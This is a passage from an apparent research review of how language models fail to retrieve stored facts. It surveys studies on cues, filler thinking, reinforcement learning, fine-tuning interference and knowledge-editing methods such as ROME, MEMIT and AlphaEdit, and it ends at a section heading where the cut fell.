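### Famous people or strong links?

In Scientist QA, by contrast, the models made fewer errors in all eight settings when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The gap was widest for Claude with low thinking, which erred 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% when the right one was. The models also didn't favor the more famous scientist when they lacked the facts, choosing that scientist 45 to 50% of the time when they had only one check right.

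Part of the conflict comes from what each study counts as popular.

| Study | What counts as popular | Effect | Check that the model holds the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An answer that many similar training prompts share | More errors on the rare prompts | None in the rate itself |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Page views of an answer option | Little in small models, 6 to 7 points of accuracy lost in two larger ones | Open question first, for five small models |
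| Lehmann and colleagues | Page views of a river, city or other entity | Models are 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger entity is also the more popular | The model's own stated numbers |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Page views, page length and links of a scientist's article | Fewer errors when the wrong scientist is more famous | Two yes-or-no questions |

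In the overshadowing experiments, popularity describes the link between a context and an answer, not a person. A scientist's link to the award in the question can be strong or weak regardless of how famous the scientist is. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* draws this distinction and attributes the errors to strong links between scientists and particular institutions, awards or roles. This explanation would reconcile its results with overshadowing, but the researchers reached it by ruling out fame, and they could not count the links because the training data of the four model families is secret.

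A simpler explanation is that the tasks require knowledge about different people. The decisive fact in Scientist QA rules out the wrong scientist, so it helps to know a lot about that person, and models usually know more about famous people. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, no stated fact rules out the famous option, and the model has to know the less famous answer. The checks support this explanation. GPT-5.2 with high thinking erred 46% of the time when it missed only the fact about the wrong scientist and 32% when it missed only the fact about the right one. The first error rate was also higher in every other setting.

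Fame and strong links can also occur together. On one MuSiQue question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici. Marguerite's page is more popular, and both women married Henry IV of France.

An open model such as OLMo would allow a direct test. Researchers could count how often each wrong candidate appears in the training text, as a measure of fame, and how often it appears with the attribute in the question, as a measure of the link. They could then choose pairs that differ in only one of these measures, and keep only the questions for which the model gives both decisive facts correctly several times when shown no options. If errors rose with the strength of the link at equal fame, that would support interference between particular facts, whereas if they rose with fame at equal link strength, a general preference for familiar names would be the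 better explanation. If the link was the cause, training that weakened only the wrong candidate's link should reduce the errors.

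## What brings an unretrieved fact back?

If a model misses an answer and later gives it without being told, the answer was probably available on the first attempt. The kind of help that worked may also show why that attempt failed. Researchers have tried giving models a first letter, more time to think, and rewards for right answers. But most kinds of help also make a correct guess more likely.

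### The tip of the tongue

A word is on the tip of the tongue when a person feels sure they know it but can't produce it. In *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) brought on several hundred of these states by reading people definitions of rare English words. Before the word came, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell. The closer they were to recalling the word, the more accurate this partial knowledge was.

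In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991), Alan Brown (not Roger Brown, McNeill's co-author) reported that related words often come to mind during this experience. He left open whether these words block the missing one or the missing word is only partly active. The same question arises for language models, whose errors could come from interference or from a weak memory.

### A first letter after 21 failures

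In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They collected 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and reworded them so that no prompt copied a dictionary. Each model had 21 attempts to produce each word, one with greedy decoding and 20 sampled at a temperature of 1. Depending on the model, 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words did not appear in any attempt.

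The researchers then gave the models the first letter of each missed word, or its first character in Chinese, and took 20 more samples. For comparison, they repeated the original prompt without a hint and tried a wrong letter. The table shows how often the missed word appeared at least once.

| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| None (plain retry) | 11.2% | 4.5% |
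| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer, "unilateralism", in all 20 samples.

The low score with a wrong letter is weak evidence about memory, because a model that follows the hint cannot give the right word. The correct letter raises the score a lot, but a small increase in the probability per sample may be enough to do this. If all the missed English words were equally hard, a success rate of 11.2% over 20 samples would mean a probability of about 0.6% per sample, and 61.6% would mean about 4.7%. A letter could produce that increase just by ruling out wrong words that together had 87% of the probability. The words surely differ in difficulty, but the calculation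 shows that a letter can bring back a word without strengthening the memory of it.

### Retrieval or a narrower search?

Xia and colleagues used two controls to test what a first letter can elicit. When they gave the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. Because the prompt asked for a real word, this shows only that the models don't assemble arbitrary strings. The other control used decoys, real words that fit the definition but that a judge model had rejected as answers. Given a decoy's first letter, the models produced the decoy for 14 to 21% of the English definitions, compared with 53 to 73% for the right word when they were given its first letter for the same definitions.

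Decoys usually fit the definition less well than the right word does. When Xia and colleagues compared only pairs that fit about equally well, the English models still produced the right word more often than the decoy, 62% of the time against 33%. But the comparison covered only 44 definitions, and in Chinese the difference disappeared. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot rule out constrained search, in which a model looks through the words it knows for one that fits both the definition and the letter. Such a search requires knowing the word and its meaning, but not a stored link from the definition to the word.

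They also tested whether the models could tell which of the missed words they knew. A model could reliably pick some of the words it had missed from four options, but not others. Models could answer with the word, report that it was on the tip of their tongue, or say that they didn't know it. These reports did not distinguish the two kinds of failure. The odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were 1.06 times as high for words the model recognised as for words it didn't, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means no difference. In a wider set of models, tip-of-the-tongue reports on the English definitions ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B.

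However, recognition was a poor standard for judging the reports. When the right word was missing from the options, models still consistently chose a decoy in 28 to 41% of cases, so some "recognised" words may have been correct guesses. Models also recalled 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise when given the first letter.

### The cue that failed on facts

The first-letter cue barely worked outside vocabulary. Xia and colleagues repeated the test with four models on 120 capitals, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. Of 303 missed answers that the models could recognise, the right cue brought back 6, or 2.0%, and a wrong cue brought back 4. For English words, the right cue brought back 63% and a wrong cue 5%, so the success with definitions may not carry over to questions such as the capital of Toledo District.

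The 2.0% also doesn't show that cues are useless for facts. The four models differ greatly in size, yet each failed on between 96 and 101 of the 300 questions, which is close to the number of multiplication problems. If those problems account for most of the failures, the test provides very little evidence about whether cues help with capitals and elements. Xia and colleagues give no breakdown by type of question, but they do argue that a model can compute a product, unlike the form of a word.

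*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested ordinary factual questions and found a very different result. Supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 models, counting only answers of two or more tokens. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a token often contains several letters and these models had not failed 21 times beforehand.

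Giving a model the first token of an answer also makes the answer easier to guess. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might say Paris without knowing the fact. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their first tokens, choosing pairs in which the model had found both tokens about equally probable. Four models were more confident when continuing from the right token than from the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore have some information about the right answer beyond its type, but the preference is too weak to show that most of the corrected answers were stored.

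### Empty thinking

Thinking is a cleaner test than a letter because it gives the model no outside information. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many facts that models encode but fail to recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigates two possible mechanisms: the extra tokens give the model more computation, and the related facts it writes down prime the answer.

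To isolate the effect of computation, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which ask for a single fact.

| Thinking | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary | 27.9 | 56.9 |

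By these figures, meaningless text produced about 77% of the gain from thinking on the first set and 87% on the second. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole benefit. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more text improved results up to about 2,048 tokens and then made them worse.

Gekhman and colleagues took up to 100 samples per question and counted a question as solved if any sample was right. The content of the thinking mattered more on this measure, and empty text never did as well as real thinking.

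The result is relevant to whether competitors only slow retrieval or also lower its maximum accuracy. Some errors disappeared when the model had more steps, as they would if retrieval had run out of layers. For example, Gemini said without thinking that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but gave the correct year, 2018, after the repeated sentence. But a weakly stored date with no competitor might also take more steps to retrieve, and the experiment did not measure how many competitors each question had.

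### Priming by related facts

To test the second mechanism, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had written while thinking. They removed any that restated the question or explicitly linked it to an answer, then gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The list helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. When they used the list in place of the model's thinking, results on EntityQuestions matched those of ordinary thinking, with far fewer tokens.

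In one example, Gemini was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. This may be priming, but the list also rules out nine tempting wrong answers and supplies the ninth king, who is a specific cue for the tenth if the model learned the kings in order. The filter also left in statements that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question, so some lists may have given hints.

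If interference blocks retrieval, related facts should make recall worse when they strengthen a competing answer, much as practising some words in a category made people worse at recalling the others. Gekhman and colleagues did not sort the related facts by whether they better fit the correct answer or a competing one.

### Can a model mislead itself?

The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check whether the facts in the tested model's thinking were true. On SimpleQA-Verified, the tested model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all those facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

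Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with only true ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, and they take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts make wrong answers more likely. This evidence is weak, because random error in the rates also lowers the slope. Some rates came from as few as 10 samples, and a true rate of 50% measured with 10 samples is typically off by about 16 points.

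False facts that a model generates can probably mislead it, since a false statement in the prompt acts as a cue just as a true one does. But a model may also write something false because it knows little about the subject, in which case that lack of knowledge, rather than the false fact, causes the wrong answer. Inserting or correcting a false fact while leaving the rest of the model's thinking unchanged would show whether the fact changes the answer.

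### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights by rewarding some of its outputs. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning first. Each model answered every training question five times, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each answer right or wrong. Training then made the answers that scored above the average of the five more probable and the others less probable. The right answer was included in training only when the model produced it.

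To make sure the models had not learned the tested facts during training, the researchers removed every test question they found that asked about the same fact as a training question. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after training.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
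| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Results barely improved on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely produced a right answer to begin with. On the other datasets, Yang and colleagues conclude that training made stored facts easier to reach. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among the Natural Questions items that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right samples, but only 6 to 13% of those with none. After training, one or two samples yielded as many right answers as 16 to 32 had before. The gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller with 256 samples.

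The questions that were never answered correctly in 128 samples were also the most useful for training. Training on those alone gave 83% of the full gain on average. Correct answers to some of these questions occasionally turned up during training, and the rewards then made those answers more common.

Part of the measured gain may come from the judge. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 answers from before training and 59 from after, a gain of 14 points, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge wrongly rejected 11 right answers before training and 5 after, so the models may have learned to phrase answers in a way that the judge accepts more easily. With samples this small, the difference between the two gains is uncertain.

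Better guessing could explain some of the rest. A plausible guess would also turn up somewhere in 256 samples, so the narrowing gap doesn't prove that the right answers were stored. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on right answers gained 4.7 to 6.0 points and reinforcement learning gained 5.3 to 7.9. Both methods may have taught the models which answers are common. But on Natural Questions, fine-tuning gained at most 2.6 points. Gains from reinforcement learning also carried over from one question set to another, which is evidence that they don't come from habits specific to one set.

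### What the help may have done

All of these results are compatible with stored facts that models fail to reach, but they don't agree on the obstacle.

| What the help may do | Results that fit | Results that fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat a competitor | A letter that excludes "isolationism" brings out "unilateralism" | "Let me think." excludes no competitor, yet it helps |
| Restore the context of learning | Related facts help more than filler | First letters and filler are unlikely to resemble the text in which the model learned the fact |
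| Strengthen a weak memory | Extra computation helps, and training repairs an answer more often if it already appeared in some samples | None clearly, but this account does not say which related facts should help most |
| Narrow a guess | A letter also brings out decoys | Filler narrows nothing, and right English words came out more often than decoys that fit equally well |

A little direct evidence supports weak memories. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) copied three small models' hidden states for an object's description into a neutral prompt. This raised the probability of the object's name, but the factor of increase was 5 to 12 times smaller for objects the model had failed to name than for similar objects it had named. A partly blocked name might give the same result.

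In the "unilateralism" example, Xia and colleagues told the model that "isolationism" was wrong and let it either name the word or say it didn't know. It said it didn't know. Ruling out the main competitor was not enough to bring the word back in this case, although being allowed to say it didn't know may have made another attempt less likely.

A larger version of that test could measure how much a competitor matters. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 2% and the main competitor has 90%. Deleting the competitor from the possible outputs raises the right answer to 20%, only because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. If weakening the competitor inside the model raises the right answer well above 20%, the competitor must also have been interfering with retrieval at an earlier step.

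Researchers could separate all four explanations by training models on invented facts. They would teach the target to some models and not others, and teach a strong competitor to half of each group. Each model would then get the same help: a first letter, related facts or filler. If the help works on targets the model never learned, it is narrowing a guess. If it works equally well on learned targets with and without a competitor, it is probably strengthening a weak memory. If it works mainly when a competitor is present, that would point to interference.

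Researchers could test the context explanation by comparing how much two kinds of facts help a model recall the target. The first kind would come from the passage that taught the target and fit the competitor equally well. The second would come from elsewhere and fit only the target. The first kind should help more if recall depends on the original context, and the second if it depends on ruling out the competitor.

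## Does writing new facts damage similar old ones?

Researchers can also test for interference by teaching a model new facts that compete with some it already knows, then retesting its old knowledge. If the new facts cause retroactive interference, they should do the most damage to old facts that resemble them. Researchers have tested this with fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new examples, and with knowledge editing, which alters the weights to change chosen facts.

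### What a model loses when it learns

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it always answered correctly and 8,000 it never did. The questions asked for a place's country, a country's capital, or the language or country of origin of a creative work. The researchers then tested the model on other questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left the new facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The final accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was 11 to 12 points lower with the new facts than without them.

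The loss depended on how much the model learned. When the researchers updated only the attention weights, the model learned 1% of the new facts and still answered 93% of the test questions correctly. When they updated only the MLPs, it learned 94% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the test questions fell to 78%.

### City-like names and random identifiers

Interference is only one possible cause of this loss. New facts might also replace old ones because the model has run out of capacity. Or training on questions the model cannot answer might teach it to guess, an explanation Kaplan and colleagues call the behavioural account.

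To separate these explanations, they invented places and taught the 1.5-billion-weight model which country each was in. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them in every condition.

Accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were. The behavioural account predicts similar damage from both kinds of name, because either kind trains the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places. The capacity account predicts that a million identifiers should do far more damage than a thousand. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits,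 which is very little for 1.5 billion weights. The model was probably far from full, so capacity could still matter in a model closer to its limit.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with tokens from the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer vectors for each kind of name and for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts with each kind of name.

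| Invented names | Cosine with real cities | Loss on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The form of the answers hardly mattered. With a million facts, city-like names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points and identifiers a drop of about 4, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

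These results could also have a narrower, behavioural explanation. The invented cities had randomly chosen countries, so the model may have learned to pick a country at random for any city-like name. This habit would spread most to the names that look most like real cities. The model's wrong answers could help to decide between this explanation and interference. If interference is the cause, the model should place a real city in the countries of the invented places most similar to it. Kaplan and colleagues report how far accuracy fell, but not which countries the model gave instead.

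### Answer effect times key overlap

Their own explanation uses the linear associative memory, in which the matrix $W$ gives answer $y$, with vector $u_y$, a score of $u_y^\top W k$ for a subject with key $k$. Suppose the model trains on a new fact $j$ with key $k_j$ and answer $a_j$. The training loss is $-\ln p_{a_j}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$. The slope of this loss is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the score of the right answer and $p_y$ with respect to any other score. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by

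$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^\top, \qquad \bar{u}_j = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\, k_h = \underbrace{\eta\, u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)}_{\text{answer effect}} \times \underbrace{k_j^\top k_h}_{\text{key overlap}}$$

For example, suppose the model gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 50% as Bergadena's country, then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Let the answer vectors be orthogonal and $\eta$ be 0.5. If Bergadena's key overlaps Milan's by 0.8, Greece's score for Milan rises by $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ and Italy's falls by $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.20$, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.56. With an overlap of 0.05, the lead would shrink by only 0.035.

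When the model learns many facts, their effects partly cancel because they favour different countries. What remains grows with the square root of $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the new keys and the old one. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $m_h$ is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead should suffer most, and they did. In the first experiment, questions that the 1.5-billion-weight model had answered correctly only under some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for those it had always got right.

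The formula fits less well if the cosines in the table are used as the key overlap. Ten thousand city-like names give an $S_h$ of about $10{,}000 \times 0.71^2 \approx 5{,}000$. A million identifiers give about 200,000, forty times as much, but they did less damage (at most 4 points, compared with 10.3). The formula would rank the two correctly only if the identifiers' overlap were below about 0.07. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a model's hidden states all share a large common component, which raises every cosine. Whitening removes such components, and Hu and colleagues found that keys were close to orthogonal only after whitening.

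The derivation also assumes that the keys are fixed, but fine-tuning moved them. In a middle layer, the average cosine distance between old subjects' vectors before and after training levelled off at about 5% with identifiers and reached about 11% with city-like names, so some of the damage may come from changes to the keys. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, meant to predict which conditions do more damage but not how much more.

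### Learning with less forgetting

Self-distillation reduced the loss in the first experiment from about 15 points to 2. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on questions it already knew, to teach it the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on all the questions with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\text{teacher} \parallel \text{model})$$

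KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ was 1. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty also applies to the new facts, which the teacher hasn't learned. In the simplest version, without the temperature setting that Kaplan and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when the new answer's probability is one half plus half the probability the teacher assigned it. That is high enough for greedy decoding to produce the new answer. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability towards 100%, and by the formula above, each further update also affects similar old facts.

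Methods that limit changes to the weights kept accuracy on old facts at only 80 to 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. These limits are set without regard to which old facts overlap with the new ones. In a test with 10,000 city-like names, accuracy fell by about 3 points when the self-distillation penalty was applied only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. It fell by about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning, when the penalty was applied to 76 random tokens. The benefit therefore comes from preserving the relative scores of plausible answers, which fits the idea that competition among these answers causes the errors.

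The effect was smaller with more typical training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and tested 229 facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points relative to the original model.

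### Erased or harder to reach?

A drop in accuracy does not show whether the old facts were erased or became harder to retrieve. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference may impair retrieval without erasing the fact, but they did not test whether cues or thinking could bring the lost answers back. Recall can also get worse without new facts. When they trained the model only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to 4 or 5%.

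In an older experiment, reported in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, 23 relations one after another in repeated cycles, with 10,000 facts per relation. Accuracy on countries' official languages fell further when the models then learned related facts, such as people's native languages, than when they learned about occupations or record labels. Early in training, accuracy on a relation sometimes collapsed after a single step and recovered after the next, even though that next step taught a different relation. Most collapses came after the models learned relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place is on.

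A model that has just learned thousands of facts whose answers are continents may also answer other questions with continents, until it is trained on another relation. If so, the older facts were in the weights throughout. This explains sudden collapses better than the lasting loss that Kaplan and colleagues found.

### How an edit changes the weights

Knowledge editing makes the link between overlap and damage easier to calculate, because the change to the weights has an exact formula. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced with their study of GPT-2, changes one fact in three steps:

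1. It computes the subject's key $k_e$ at the last token of the name in a chosen MLP, averaged over several random contexts.
2. It finds an output vector $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer.
3. It changes the MLP's second matrix so that $k_e$ produces $v_e$, with as little change as possible to the outputs for other keys.

As Hu and colleagues derive it, the last step has the solution

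$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_e - W k_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

where $C = KK^\top$ and the columns of $K$ are the keys of existing knowledge, which researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_e$ gives exactly $v_e$.

MEMIT, ROME's successor, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For new keys $K_1$ with target outputs $V_1$, it changes a layer's matrix by

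$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\left(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_0$ contains keys of facts to preserve. A larger $\lambda$ protects them better but makes the new facts harder to write.

### Interference from successive edits

Multiplying ROME's new matrix by the key of another stored fact, $k_j$, shows what the edit does to that fact. Its output changes by

$$p(k_e, k_j)\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

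This is again the product of an answer effect and a key overlap, with the overlap computed after whitening. In GPT-J's first layer, the keys for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky overlap completely, so an edit that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French should also change Bukovsky's. Only a few of the pairs that Hu and colleagues compared in that layer had an overlap of 1.00, and none of the others exceeded 0.13.

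Small overlaps can add up over successive edits. After $n$ edits, the total change to fact $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,(v_{e_i} - W_{i-1} k_{e_i})$$

Hu and colleagues say that this sum grows linearly with the number of edits, which is true if the changes point the same way. A thousand edits of equal size, each with an overlap of 0.01, would then change the fact's output by ten times the size of one edit. If the changes had random directions, the total would typically be about 0.3 times the size of one edit. Each edited fact also receives interference from every edit made after it, so the first is exposed to the most edits and the last to none.

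To test this, Hu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly, and its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. They did not check whether the model lost the facts with the highest overlap first, so the experiment shows that damage accumulates, but not that overlap determines which facts are lost.

### Several facts about one subject

Overlap is greatest when two edits concern the same subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a test set of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits. They tried six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The other three methods, which were generally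 less effective, did about as well in both conditions.

The first edit in a series also succeeded much less often when the last edit was about the same subject. When Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make two edits about one subject in GPT-J, the two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1.

This happens because the methods compute the key at the name, which the model processes before it reaches the relation. The key for James is therefore the same in "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of", and a matrix can give only one output for one key. If MEMIT writes two facts with the same key in one batch, minimising the squared error moves the output towards the average of the two target vectors, which may be too weak to produce either answer. A single vector could carry both of James's new attributes, as in the geometric account of memory, but the method would have to compute that vector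 for both facts together.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares edits that take the key from the last token of the subject with edits that take it from the last token of the prompt. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so many facts get similar keys. After 300 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 96.8% with the subject's last token and 54.7% with the prompt's. After 2,000 edits, the rates were 95.6% and 0%. Both conditions used the same facts, so the comparison is useful evidence about overlap, although the end of the prompt may also be a worse place to write a fact.

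### Writing where old facts have no keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting edits to directions in which the old keys have no component. They collected the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and computed a projection $P$ onto its null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all those keys. If $\Delta$ is the change an edit would make to the weights, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so adding $\Delta P$ instead leaves the output for all those keys unchanged.

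In the earlier example of two cities with a key overlap of 0.8, this means writing a new fact about B only along the direction that distinguishes B's key from A's. B's key has a component of 0.6 in that direction, so the change to the matrix must be $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times as large as it would be along B's full key. Protecting A gets harder as the overlap grows. At an overlap of 0.99, the change must be about 7 times as large, and at an overlap of 1, no such edit exists.

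The table gives Fang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits. The side questions in CounterFact ask for the same relation about a closely related subject, while those in ZsRE, the other test set, only fall outside the scope of the edit.

| Method | CounterFact: new facts | CounterFact: side questions | ZsRE: new facts | ZsRE: side questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% | 37.0% | 31.9% |
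| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% | 18.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 94.5% | 32.6% |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure, but its accuracy still fell by almost 22 points on the closely related subjects in CounterFact, while it did not fall on the ZsRE side questions. The two sets also differ in other ways, including how answers are scored, so similarity may not explain the whole difference. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and found almost the same scores.

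They also continued past the original limit of 3,000 edits. At 5,000 CounterFact edits, the success rate was 48 to 49% in all four models they tested. That is about chance, since the test only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Two models recovered partly or almost fully by 10,000 edits, for unclear reasons. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 even at 2,000 edits, possibly because their layers are built differently.

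Liu and colleagues explain that the protection eventually fails because the old keys usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space is empty. AlphaEdit treats the directions the keys use least as unused, so each edit disturbs old facts a little, and these disturbances accumulate.

Their method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty for changing old facts, also protects earlier edits, and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits. The next table shows results on CounterFact with one edit at a time. Liu and colleagues count an answer only if it is the model's most probable output, so the scores are lower than those above.

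| Model | Edits | AlphaEdit: new facts | BetaEdit: new facts | BetaEdit: side questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 0% | 89.0% | 21.6% → 15.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 73.2% | 21.8% → 10.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 0% | 90.3% | 13.9% → 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 78.5% | 14.0% → 3.8% |

BetaEdit keeps the models usable for much longer, but after 10,000 edits they still lose at least half of their correct answers to the side questions. Liu and colleagues also say BetaEdit performs poorly with several edits to one subject.

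Other methods also try to protect earlier edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) measures how strongly each new edit acts on the keys of earlier ones. Across 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly updating the protected directions substantially reduced this leakage. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) extends the approach to merging edits made by different users. It reports that earlier null-space methods allow some leakage because they estimate the null space from a limited sample of keys.

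### Choosing which facts to test

Anyone planning an edit can estimate the risk to each stored fact beforehand by computing $p(k_e, k_j)$ with whitened keys from the layer to be edited, which measures how strongly the edit will act on that fact. The matrix $C$ needs to be computed only once, and finding each subject's key requires running the model on its name.

A test for damage after an edit should cover the facts that overlap most with the edited one, other facts about the same subject, and earlier edits. It should also include facts that the model answers inconsistently, since their correct answers have the smallest lead over the alternatives. A random sample is likely to miss local damage. If an edit spoils 20 facts out of 100,000, a sample of 500 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Random facts are still useful for detecting general damage to the model.

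For fine-tuning, the same measurement could be used to compare the new subjects with facts the model needs to keep. If the training is meant to teach only a task or a style, updating just the attention weights avoids most of the forgetting. If it has to add facts, current evidence favors self-distillation.

It remains unknown how well overlap predicts the loss of individual facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared groups of invented names, and Duan and colleagues compared pairs of edits. A direct test would rank a model's existing facts by their overlap with a planned edit, match high-overlap facts with low-overlap facts whose right answers have a similar lead over other answers, and then make the edit. If interference causes the damage, the model should lose more of the high-overlap facts, and when it answers wrongly, it should often give the answer that the edit added.

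## Do old facts return after an edit?

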